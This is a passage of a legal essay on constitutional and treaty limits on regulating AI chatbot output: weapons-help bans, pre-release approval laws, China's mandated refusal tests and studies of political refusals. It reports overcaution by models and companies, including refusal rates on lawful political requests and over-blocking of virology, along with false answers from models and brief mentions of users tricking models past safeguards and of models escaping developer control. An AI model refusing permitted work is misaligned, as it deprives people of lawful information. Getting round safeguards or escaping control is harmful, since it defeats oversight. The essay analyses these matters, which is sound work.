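Draft A's supporters could say that only a broad ban works. Salib argues that effective rules need a "buffer zone" because users can trick a model into giving answers that its developer meant to prevent. A regulator might therefore have to act when a model gives instructions for tear gas or rat poison, even if the real concern is nerve agents. He acknowledges that such a buffer might fail narrow tailoring under Ashcroft. A small buffer around weapons might survive if the government had evidence that it was necessary, but Draft A's buffer includes most of medicine.

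Draft B is much harder to challenge. It specifies the harm, does not restrict public information and gives legitimate researchers a way to get answers. Any judge would have little sympathy for a user who wanted detailed help with a mass-casualty weapon and had no legitimate use for it. If the user planned an attack, the help would also come close to speech that is unprotected under Giboney.

Its first problem is that a court might consider other measures less restrictive. Someone planning a biological attack usually needs materials as well as knowledge, so Congress could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, which would not restrict speech. The government could answer that screening has gaps. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After the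 researchers helped improve the software, it still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. This supports having more than one layer of protection, but the government would need to show that restricting answers adds useful protection beyond what better screening would provide.

Draft B's main weakness is that companies may block more than it requires. No company can know exactly where help becomes "substantial" or whether some combination of facts is public. If the penalties are high, the safest response is to block most advanced virology for unverified users. Draft B would then have some of Draft A's effects on people without an institution to vouch for them. The government would blame the companies for blocking too much, but under Pappert that argument should fail if companies cannot comply without making a great many mistakes.

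The material support law also had problems with vague terms, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Humanitarian Law Project* partly because Congress had added definitions and required knowledge. Congress could improve Draft B in the same way, by defining substantial help by reference to published tests and making a company liable only if it knew its safeguards were failing or consciously ignored evidence that they were. It could also require developers to consider applications from people without an employer. These changes would let some dangerous answers through, because a company that tested carefully and still missed a weakness would not be liable. But they would give companies less reason to refuse a student's question just because it named a virus.

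## Government approval before a model is released

Draft A and Draft B would each block some answers and leave the rest of the model in use. A legislature that did not trust companies' filters could go further and forbid anyone to release a model until the government had approved it. Users would then lose its answers about gardening and tax along with its answers about pathogens. Unlike the novelist, who knows that she asked for a diary and did not get it, they would also struggle to say what they had lost, because nobody outside the company and the regulator would have seen what the model could write.

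In the earlier example of a system that receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, a ninety-day review would hold back 900 million answers, including 9,000 to malicious users. Most people would ask an older model instead. If that model answered 95% of requests just as well, the loss would be 45 million worse answers. But malicious users can also turn to the older model, so the review prevents harm only to the extent that the new model is more dangerous than what is already available.

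If a model's output is speech that users have a right to receive, an approval requirement looks like a prior restraint, meaning a government ban or licence requirement that applies before speech reaches its audience. Courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to punishment after publication. When a publisher is punished afterwards, readers have at least had the chance to see the words and judge them for themselves.

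### A scandal sheet, a secret history and a bomb

In the 1920s Minnesota let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Jay Near's Saturday Press accused Minneapolis officials of tolerating gangsters, and after nine issues a court barred him from publishing any such paper again. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4 in Near v. Minnesota (1931), holding that officials could sue for libel after publication but the state could not block publication in advance. The Court allowed for a few exceptions, such as publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

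Near is a closer match for AI than its age suggests, because the order covered issues that nobody had written yet. A judge had read nine earlier issues and predicted what later ones would contain. A regulator makes the same kind of prediction when it tests a model on a few thousand prompts and then decides whether the public may have the model's answers to other prompts.

The Pentagon Papers case, New York Times v. United States (1971), concerned a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The government kept the Times from printing further instalments for about two weeks, until the Court ruled six to three that the government had not justified the restraint. Justice Stewart, in an opinion that Justice White joined, could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Several justices also thought it important that Congress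 had never authorised court orders blocking publication. A statute requiring approval before a model is released would remove the objection about authorisation, but not Stewart's objection that the harm was too uncertain.

In United States v. Progressive (1979), the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and Judge Robert Warren blocked the article because of what readers might build. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had worked it out from unclassified sources and interviews. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking it would infringe the magazine's rights, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. He also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

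Warren's reasoning is the best precedent for a government that wants to withhold a model because of a small chance of an enormous harm, but it is still weak support. The Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed the government to seek the order, and Warren barred only the restricted technical information, so Morland could publish his argument about secrecy without it. The government dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information, and no appeals court ruled on the order.

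### Licensing films

Freedman v. Maryland (1965) is more useful for drafting an approval law because it dealt with a permanent licensing system. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction unanimously. It did not forbid states to review films in advance, but it required three safeguards:

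1. The censor must go to court to keep a film off the screen, and must prove there that the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. Before a judge rules, the censor may hold the film back only for a short, fixed period.
3. The court must decide promptly.

The Supreme Court was more specific about what counts as "short" in later cases. In 1968 it rejected a Chicago procedure that could take 57 days before a film dispute reached a judge. In 1971 it read deadlines into a customs law on obscene imports, giving officials 14 days to start a court case and the judge 60 days to finish it.

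These requirements are much looser when a licence has nothing to do with content. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the city required a permit for large events in its parks, and a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana objected that the rules lacked Freedman's safeguards. The Court held that the city needed only clear standards for permits and a way for rejected applicants to go to court.

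### Testing Mark and Scher's analysis

Mark and Scher think an AI approval scheme would probably survive. Their argument has four steps:

1. The First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, so a law that withholds weights may restrict no speech.
2. Even if it does restrict speech, it is an "administrative" prior restraint, and the procedure itself gives a disappointed developer enough protection.
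3. A law that classified AI research as secret would be a "classic" prior restraint, because it would stop scientists from publishing what they had found. The government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.
4. The main obstacles to an approval scheme therefore lie in administrative law. Congress would have to pass a new statute, and an agency might write its rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

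The third step is sound. A scientific paper is among the clearest examples of speech, and the Atomic Energy Act, which they suggest as a precedent for secrecy, is the statute the government used against The Progressive magazine.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is harder to accept. Mark and Scher model their scheme on the agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors, none of which decides what people may read. In each system the company must show that its product is safe, whereas Freedman puts the burden of proof on the government. An approval law built like drug regulation would therefore fail if a court applied Freedman in full, and the government's best hope would be to persuade the court that the law resembles a park permit requirement.

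Whether an approval requirement regulates conduct or speech depends on what the regulator tests. Checking whether a model can break into a hospital's network tests its conduct, while grading its answer to a question about how to grow a virus tests its speech. Most safety evaluations include both kinds of test, so the government could cite the first kind and a developer the second.

An approval law would also need more than good procedure. Freedman's safeguards were meant to ensure that only unprotected films were kept off the screen. An approval law could block a model because of one dangerous ability even when nearly all its other output is lawful, so the government would still have to justify the amount of lawful speech lost. The TikTok decision shows that the government can justify such a loss, at least when its reason does not depend on content.

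The government's justification should also depend on how the model is released. If a company runs the model on its own servers, officials can order the company to suspend it once a danger appears, which is a less restrictive alternative to blocking its release. If the company posts the weights online, people copy them and no later order can retrieve the copies, so "irreparable" describes that kind of release much better than it describes a chatbot the company can switch off.

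### Three cases about code

The government would avoid much of this argument if weights were not speech. Both sides of the debate over whether they are speech rely on lawsuits over computer programs.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a paper and as source code, the form in which programmers read and write software. Federal rules treated encryption software as a weapon, so he needed an export licence to post it online. A district court ruled for him in 1996. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one, because cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other. The licensing rules also failed to meet nearly every requirement in Freedman. Officials had ninety days to decide or refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

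The *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on whether object code, the version a computer runs, is speech, though Mark and Scher read the panel as denying that it is. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they could decide it. The panel's decision is therefore not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same controls because he wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The government let him export the code in a printed book but required a licence for the electronic version. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people cannot. But it expected courts to apply intermediate scrutiny because a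 computer could also run the electronic version.

In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, whose magazine's website had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech, since a programmer could learn from it, but upheld an order to take it down because the law targeted what the program did. A program can produce its result at the click of a mouse, without anyone having to understand it and decide to act on it, as a cook must with a recipe.

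### A compilation that nobody can read

These cases do not fit weights well. Programmers read source code, and a few can follow object code, but nobody learns chemistry by studying the billions of numbers in a model. In Lawfare, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein rely on the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct. Under that test, courts look for an intent to convey a particular message and a strong likelihood that viewers will understand it, and weights show neither.

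That test may be too narrow, since the parade organisers in Hurley won without a particular message. Unreadability is also an awkward basis for a constitutional rule. The professors point out that leading experts needed months to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. It would be odd if an old file of weights became speech because researchers got much better at this.

Paradis separates a system's instructions from its data. He would give the algorithms that run a model only the intermediate scrutiny of O'Brien. He treats the weights as data drawn from speech that people chose, and he compares that choice to a compiler's "selection and arrangement" of other people's material, which copyright law protects, and to the curated feeds protected in Moody. His best example is a model trained only on Fox News transcripts, which would answer quite differently from one trained on MSNBC. He excludes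 models built for purposes such as folding proteins because they are not made from speech.

The Fox News example is persuasive. If Congress banned the release of models trained on conservative news, no court should accept the defence that the weights are only numbers. But Paradis goes further and wants strict scrutiny for any law aimed at the size or release of language models, as he would for a law on the resolution of images or the tone of music. Ward v. Rock Against Racism is a problem for this argument, because New York City's control of concert sound directly affected the music and still got only intermediate scrutiny.

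So a court could accept that weights sometimes carry protected choices and still review most approval laws under the intermediate standard. That would depend on why the government was holding the model back. *Corley* helps the government if the danger is an agent that attacks computers without further human involvement, but much less if the danger is a written explanation of how to grow a virus, because somebody has to read the explanation, as with a recipe.

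### What users lose when the weights stay locked up

Users of a hosted chatbot never see its weights, and most only want its answers. A ban on releasing the weights would deprive them of those answers, just as a ban on supplying cinemas with film reels would deprive audiences of the film. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* mentioned people in a similar position, the "potential recipients of encryption's bounty", who would benefit from the code without looking at it.

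Listeners therefore still have a claim even if Salib and his colleagues are right about weights. The first step of Mark and Scher's argument also settles less than it seems to, because they accept that the First Amendment probably protects what people write with a model, and no one can write with a model without its weights.

The claim is a weak basis for a lawsuit, though. Nobody has an account with an unreleased model, so users would struggle to show the specific connection that Murthy requires. The novelist could not show a refused request or say how the new model's diary would have differed from the old one's. The company could assert its future users' rights, as Character Technologies did in Garcia, but only if it wanted to release the model. If it welcomed the delay, users would have no willing supplier.

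Someone who wants to download open weights has a stronger claim. A university researcher, for example, can name the model, explain that she needs the weights to study or retrain it, and show that access through a website would not be enough. But no one can undo the release of open weights, which weakens her case.

Users have most reason to worry about how an approval requirement affects the answers of models that pass. Suppose a company is waiting for the Commerce Department's decision, and its new model tends to criticise the administration's tariffs. The company has billions of dollars tied up in the release and can guess what would please the officials deciding, so it softens those answers without being told to. The model is released on time, and its users never learn that the answers changed. In Lakewood, the case about newspaper racks, the Supreme Court gave this kind of self-censorship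 as a reason for striking down licences that depend on an official's discretion. It let the newspaper sue without first applying for a permit because self-censorship leaves so little evidence.

The strongest reason to insist on written standards that officials cannot interpret loosely is that they protect users who will never be able to prove they lost anything.

### The MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER proposals

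By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious plans for regulating the most advanced models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each plan would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only bill that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime, with approval required before a developer may release an advanced model, and they say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That would be an improvement for anyone refused approval, because a statute can include deadlines and a right to sue. A company facing informal pressure has to argue, as the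 publishers did in Bantam Books, that a request was really an order.

MONITOR would need all of Freedman's safeguards if a court found its tests content-based. The government would have to decide by a fixed date, after which the developer could release the model unless the government had gone to court. No court has said how long that period could be for software. Testing a model takes longer than watching a film, so judges might accept two or three months. But the deadline would have to cover the whole process, including verification by the independent organisations MONITOR relies on. If it started only when their report arrived, they could delay a release indefinitely.

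The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or public use. According to Hashim and colleagues' summary, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If the final text were no more specific than that, the Secretary would have almost as much discretion as the mayor had in Lakewood.

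The draft's emergency power is easier to defend. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promised due process and limited this power to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", a standard close to Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case. Such an order might take effect before any hearing, so it should expire within days unless a judge extends it. If the Secretary halted a model already in use, account holders could sue too, and they could show exactly what they had lost.

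Most of the draft's other measures would not take effect for eighteen months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. The delay might help in court, though, since officials could publish their standards before they refused anyone.

Another part of the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. This would barely affect listeners. A cap on computing power regulates conduct, regardless of what any model writes. Users might have to wait longer for better models, but they have no right to receive the output of a model that hasn't been trained.

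Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, on July 23 with four cosponsors (*Congress moves at tech pace*). It would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, which is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

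That makes it the mildest for developers day to day, and the duty to report mostly raises a question of compelled speech. But its power to block a model would need its own standard. A regulator that can stop a release without finding that the developer broke a rule has more discretion than one that enforces a strict but specific code, and so has more opportunity to punish a model for its opinions.

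| Proposal | Deadline it would need | Standard it would need | Court review it would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | A fixed date for each decision, covering outside evaluators too, with release allowed if officials miss it | Published tests for specific harms, unrelated to the model's opinions | If the tests are content-based, the government must go to court and prove its case; if neutral, a prompt appeal by the developer may do |
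| SAFE AI Act, ordinary blocks | The same, counted from the day evaluators receive a finished model | A definition of unacceptable danger | The same |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency orders | Expiry within days unless a judge extends the order | Serious and immediate danger, with evidence | An urgent hearing, open to users if the model is already in use |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | A short limit between an evaluator's warning and a decision to block | A trigger written into the blocking power itself | The same as for MONITOR |

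Congress could borrow a standard from a draft bill that safety advocates dislike, which Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers and Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He may be right about the policy, but the casualty threshold and list of causes have a constitutional advantage because they leave officials much less room to act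 on a dislike of what the model says. Congress could keep that advantage while lowering the thresholds or dropping the word "imminent".

Whatever standard applied, courts would have difficulty reviewing the government's decision in public. The best evidence that a model can help build a weapon is a transcript of it doing so, which nobody should publish. In the Progressive case, lawyers argued partly over sealed documents that some of the magazine's editors could not read. A judge reviewing a blocked model would probably also have to rely on sealed evidence, and users would have to trust the decision without seeing the reasons for it.

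Congress could reduce the problem by letting the regulator approve part of a release. The regulator might allow a hosted version with filters but not let the company post the weights, or it might approve everything except the model's ability to act on other computers. The novelist could then get her diary from the new model while the government and the company litigated the disputed parts in a closed courtroom.

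## The right to receive information outside the United States

Congress is still debating whether AI companies should have to wait for government approval, but China has required such approval for public chatbots since August 2023. A Chinese national standard also sets target refusal rates. Most democracies have nothing similar, but many have joined treaties that explicitly protect the right to receive information, so a user's right to AI output there depends less on whether anyone is speaking than it does under the First Amendment.

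### Treaties that mention the listener

The main global treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 countries have joined. Its Article 19 gives people the right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", including across borders, as quoted by the think tank The Future of Free Speech (2023). Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, also includes the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas". A European reader can cite this text, whereas Corliss Lamont had to persuade the US Supreme Court that the addressee of a magazine had any right of his own.

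Neither article makes protection depend on who produced the information. If the novelist lived in Lyon and France had passed California's law, she would still have to show that a chatbot's draft counts as information or ideas, but she would not have to identify a speaker behind the draft who has rights.

The Covenant would be of little use to her in California, because the United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that Article 19 would not be enforceable in American courts without further legislation. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The European Convention has its own court in Strasbourg, where people can bring claims after their national courts have rejected them.

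### The three-part test

Both treaties let a government restrict expression if it meets three conditions:

1. Legality. A law must authorise the restriction, and must be clear enough for people to foresee how it will affect them.
2. Legitimate aim. The government must be pursuing one of the aims the treaty lists, such as national security, public health or the rights of others.
3. Necessity and proportionality. The restriction must meet a real need, go no further than that need requires, and do enough good to justify the expression lost.

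The third condition covers much of the same ground as narrow tailoring, including the search for less restrictive alternatives, but the two systems differ in several ways:

| | Three-part test | American scrutiny |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the level of review depend on content? | Not formally, though Strasbourg judges give governments more latitude on morals than on political speech | Yes, because content-based laws normally get strict scrutiny |
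| What happens to a vague law? | It fails the first condition | The challenger brings a separate vagueness claim |
| Which aims count? | Only those in the treaty | Any interest the court finds compelling or important |
| Do judges weigh the harm prevented against the speech lost? | Yes, openly | Not normally as a separate step |

The treaty's wording makes it easier for the novelist to establish a right to receive information than to win her case. A French self-harm filter would easily pass the second condition, because health is a listed aim. She could challenge the filter under the first, because a law that leaves the whole protocol to the company makes it hard to foresee what a chatbot will refuse. Under the third, judges would weigh her diary against the protection of suicidal users and might well side with the state.

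### Two Turkish cases

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with overbroad website blocking in *Case of Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). A criminal court in Denizli had ordered one site blocked. The site was hosted on Google Sites, and its owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The next day, the telecommunications authority told the Denizli court that it could block the site only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the court agreed.

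Ahmet Yıldırım, a PhD student, published his academic work on an unrelated site on the same service. He asked the Denizli court to block only the offending site's address, but the court refused. Prosecutors dropped the original case in March 2011 because they could not identify the accused, but Yıldırım still could not open his own site in April 2012.

He won in Strasbourg because the blocking was not "prescribed by law" (UK Human Rights Blog, *Turkish block on Google site breached Article 10 rights, rules Strasbourg*, 2013). Turkish law let judges block a particular publication, but not the whole service that hosted it. The facts resemble those of Pappert, the Pennsylvania blocking case, but the Strasbourg court ruled on a narrower ground. A legislature could answer this objection by passing a clearer law, and a court would then have to decide whether blocking the whole service was necessary.

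The judgment also quotes guidance on Article 19 from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant. The committee wrote that restrictions on websites and similar systems "generally should be content-specific" and that generic bans are not allowed. American law, by contrast, is strictest with content-specific rules. Under the committee's approach, closing an entire chatbot over a few unlawful answers would be hardest for a government to justify. A filter on one topic would be easier to defend, unless its purpose was to suppress criticism of the government, which the same passage rules out.

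In Cengiz v. Turkey (2015), three academics also won a challenge to a block on all of YouTube, which a court had ordered over ten videos. Mondaq's *European Court of Human Rights rules Turkey's YouTube ban violated rights* describes the result as a violation of the right to receive as well as impart information. But Yıldırım had lost his own site, and the academics used YouTube in their work and posted videos there. In Akdeniz v. Turkey (2014), the European Court rejected a complaint from a man who wanted to listen to music on two blocked websites, partly because he could find music elsewhere. Even under a treaty that expressly protects the right to receive information, someone who merely prefers one chatbot to another may have no case.

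### Aswad's argument and the replies to it

Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, applies the global standard to generative AI. She argues that:

- people have a right to seek and receive information of any kind, including AI outputs;
- someone who shares an output as part of their own speech also exercises the right to impart information;
- a government that restricts outputs must therefore satisfy the limits in the treaty; and
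- companies that offer general-purpose AI should respect freedom of expression too.

Aswad's argument resembles those that Volokh and colleagues make for listeners and users under the First Amendment, but her task is easier. The Covenant refers to information "of all kinds", so she does not have to infer a reader's right from a clause about speech. Bassini's *Speech without a Speaker* also relies on the right to receive information, but under European constitutional law.

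Aswad claims the right for Grok's readers, who are human, so the objection that human rights are for humans is true but does not answer Aswad's argument. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, made a similar point after Grok insulted Polish politicians in July 2025. He said that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence", as Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) reported.

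The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that the Strasbourg court has not yet ruled on generative AI, and that lawyers still debate whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression. It suggests considering how much control a person had over the output, how and why the developers designed the system, what the output conveys, and how closely it matches what the user intended.

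These criteria would favour the novelist, who chose the character and the scene and plans to rewrite the draft. They suit someone who asks a chatbot how a new tax works less well, because she has no expression of her own to assess. But elsewhere the note treats biased training data as a threat to the right to receive information and warns that badly designed filters can become censorship. Those warnings make most sense if users have an interest in the answers, whoever their author is.

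### What companies owe their users

Aswad's last point has no equivalent in First Amendment law, which leaves a company free to refuse whatever it likes. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights and look for ways to honour them where local law conflicts. The principles are not binding, so the novelist could not sue under them.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, used this standard to test ten commercial models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked them for flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments in five countries that restrict political speech, including China and Thailand, and five that mostly do not, including the United States and Chile. The requests came from Australia, where such criticism is lawful. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive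 countries and 14% of those about the other five.

In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king.

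The board could not tell why the models behaved this way and warned that a model's own explanation for a refusal is unreliable. It wants companies to tell users when a law or government request has influenced an answer, and to name the country. This notice would also help an American user who has to prove that the government caused a refusal.

### China's refusal tests

China has made mandated refusals part of the process for launching a chatbot. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the main duties. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security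 assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. The regulator can fine or close companies that break its content rules. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the process, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these duties into tests. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the filing that companies must complete. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks, from subverting state power to age discrimination and breaches of privacy. Its reference method for testing refusals works as follows:

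1. The assessor builds a bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, covering 17 of the risks.
2. The assessor builds a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health.
3. Both banks need updating at least once a month.
4. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

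In a separate test of the model's output, at least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Under the standard, companies should also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy", keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

The 5% ceiling looks like a protection against over-refusal, and the standard goes further by requiring models to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or designed to elicit illegal content. An American company would call that compelled speech. But this duty gives Chinese users less than it seems to, because the answer must still avoid harming the national image. A model can satisfy both requirements by answering a question about the political system with the official account. Users might be better off with a refusal, because they would at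 least know that something was missing.

### What Chinese models decline to answer

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They chose subjects that the Chinese government had censored on social media or Wikipedia, or that appeared in Human Rights Watch reports. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology cannot fully explain it.

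Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a more controlled design. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same petition might concern Beijing, Washington or an invented town. Half the requests expressed an opinion, and half involved organising other people. Four Chinese models, asked in English, refused as follows:

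| Type of request | Share refused |
| --- | --- |
| About China | 86.1% |
| The same requests about a foreign democracy | 24.0% |
| The same requests about a fictional place | 28.5% |
| Expressing an opinion | 32.6% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% |
| Organising people in support of the government | 53.7% |

The models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anybody. Confusion between criticism and organising does not fully explain these refusals. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead, the three that never refused this task correctly labelled such criticism as mobilising nobody 95.2% of the time. The companies may be blocking too much because regulators punish a forbidden answer more severely than a needless refusal. SB 243's damages create the same incentive.

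In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries was much smaller. But the models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore understate the information that Chinese-language users lose.

Neither study proves that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least in Pan and Xu's test, predates the Interim Measures, but its academic origins might explain the difference. American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment also refused 22.9% of requests about China and none about a foreign democracy, although Chinese law did not require them to. Training data can also affect a model's answers. Osmonbekov describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers trained a Llama model further on 6,400 examples of Chinese state-scripted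 news. The retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

### How far the Chinese example reaches

China's experience is good evidence of how broad political mandates affect users. Users there have lost access to criticism, help with lawful petitions and basic biographical facts, and some have received false answers with no sign that anything was wrong. People in other countries can also be affected, because anyone who downloads a model's weights gets whatever restrictions its developer trained into them.

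This is much weaker evidence about a rule like Draft B, the hypothetical law against substantial help with mass-casualty weapons. A weapons rule can specify tests and exempt public information, whereas "harming the national image" can cover almost any criticism. Both studies used political questions, so they did not measure how many biology students a weapons filter would block or how many attacks it would prevent. American users could also challenge an overbroad rule before independent judges.

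Opponents of narrow rules can still reasonably worry that regulators with a bank of questions every model must refuse could easily add a political one. This worry is more an argument for publishing the test criteria and letting courts review changes to them than for having no rule about weapons.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this group. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

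None of them expressly requires a general-purpose model to refuse anything. The Act bans some uses of AI outright, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, but it has no list of forbidden questions. The duty to reduce systemic risks can still lead to refusals. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists training a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safety measure, alongside filtering data and limiting access.

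A European who was denied an answer this way would have trouble blaming the Act, since the company chose the method. But she would have one argument that an American lacks, because Article 10 can require governments to protect expression even between private parties, according to the Council of Europe's note. She could argue that a state that pushes companies to reduce risks must also stop them from filtering far more than necessary, though no judgment of the European Court of Human Rights has yet applied that duty to a chatbot.
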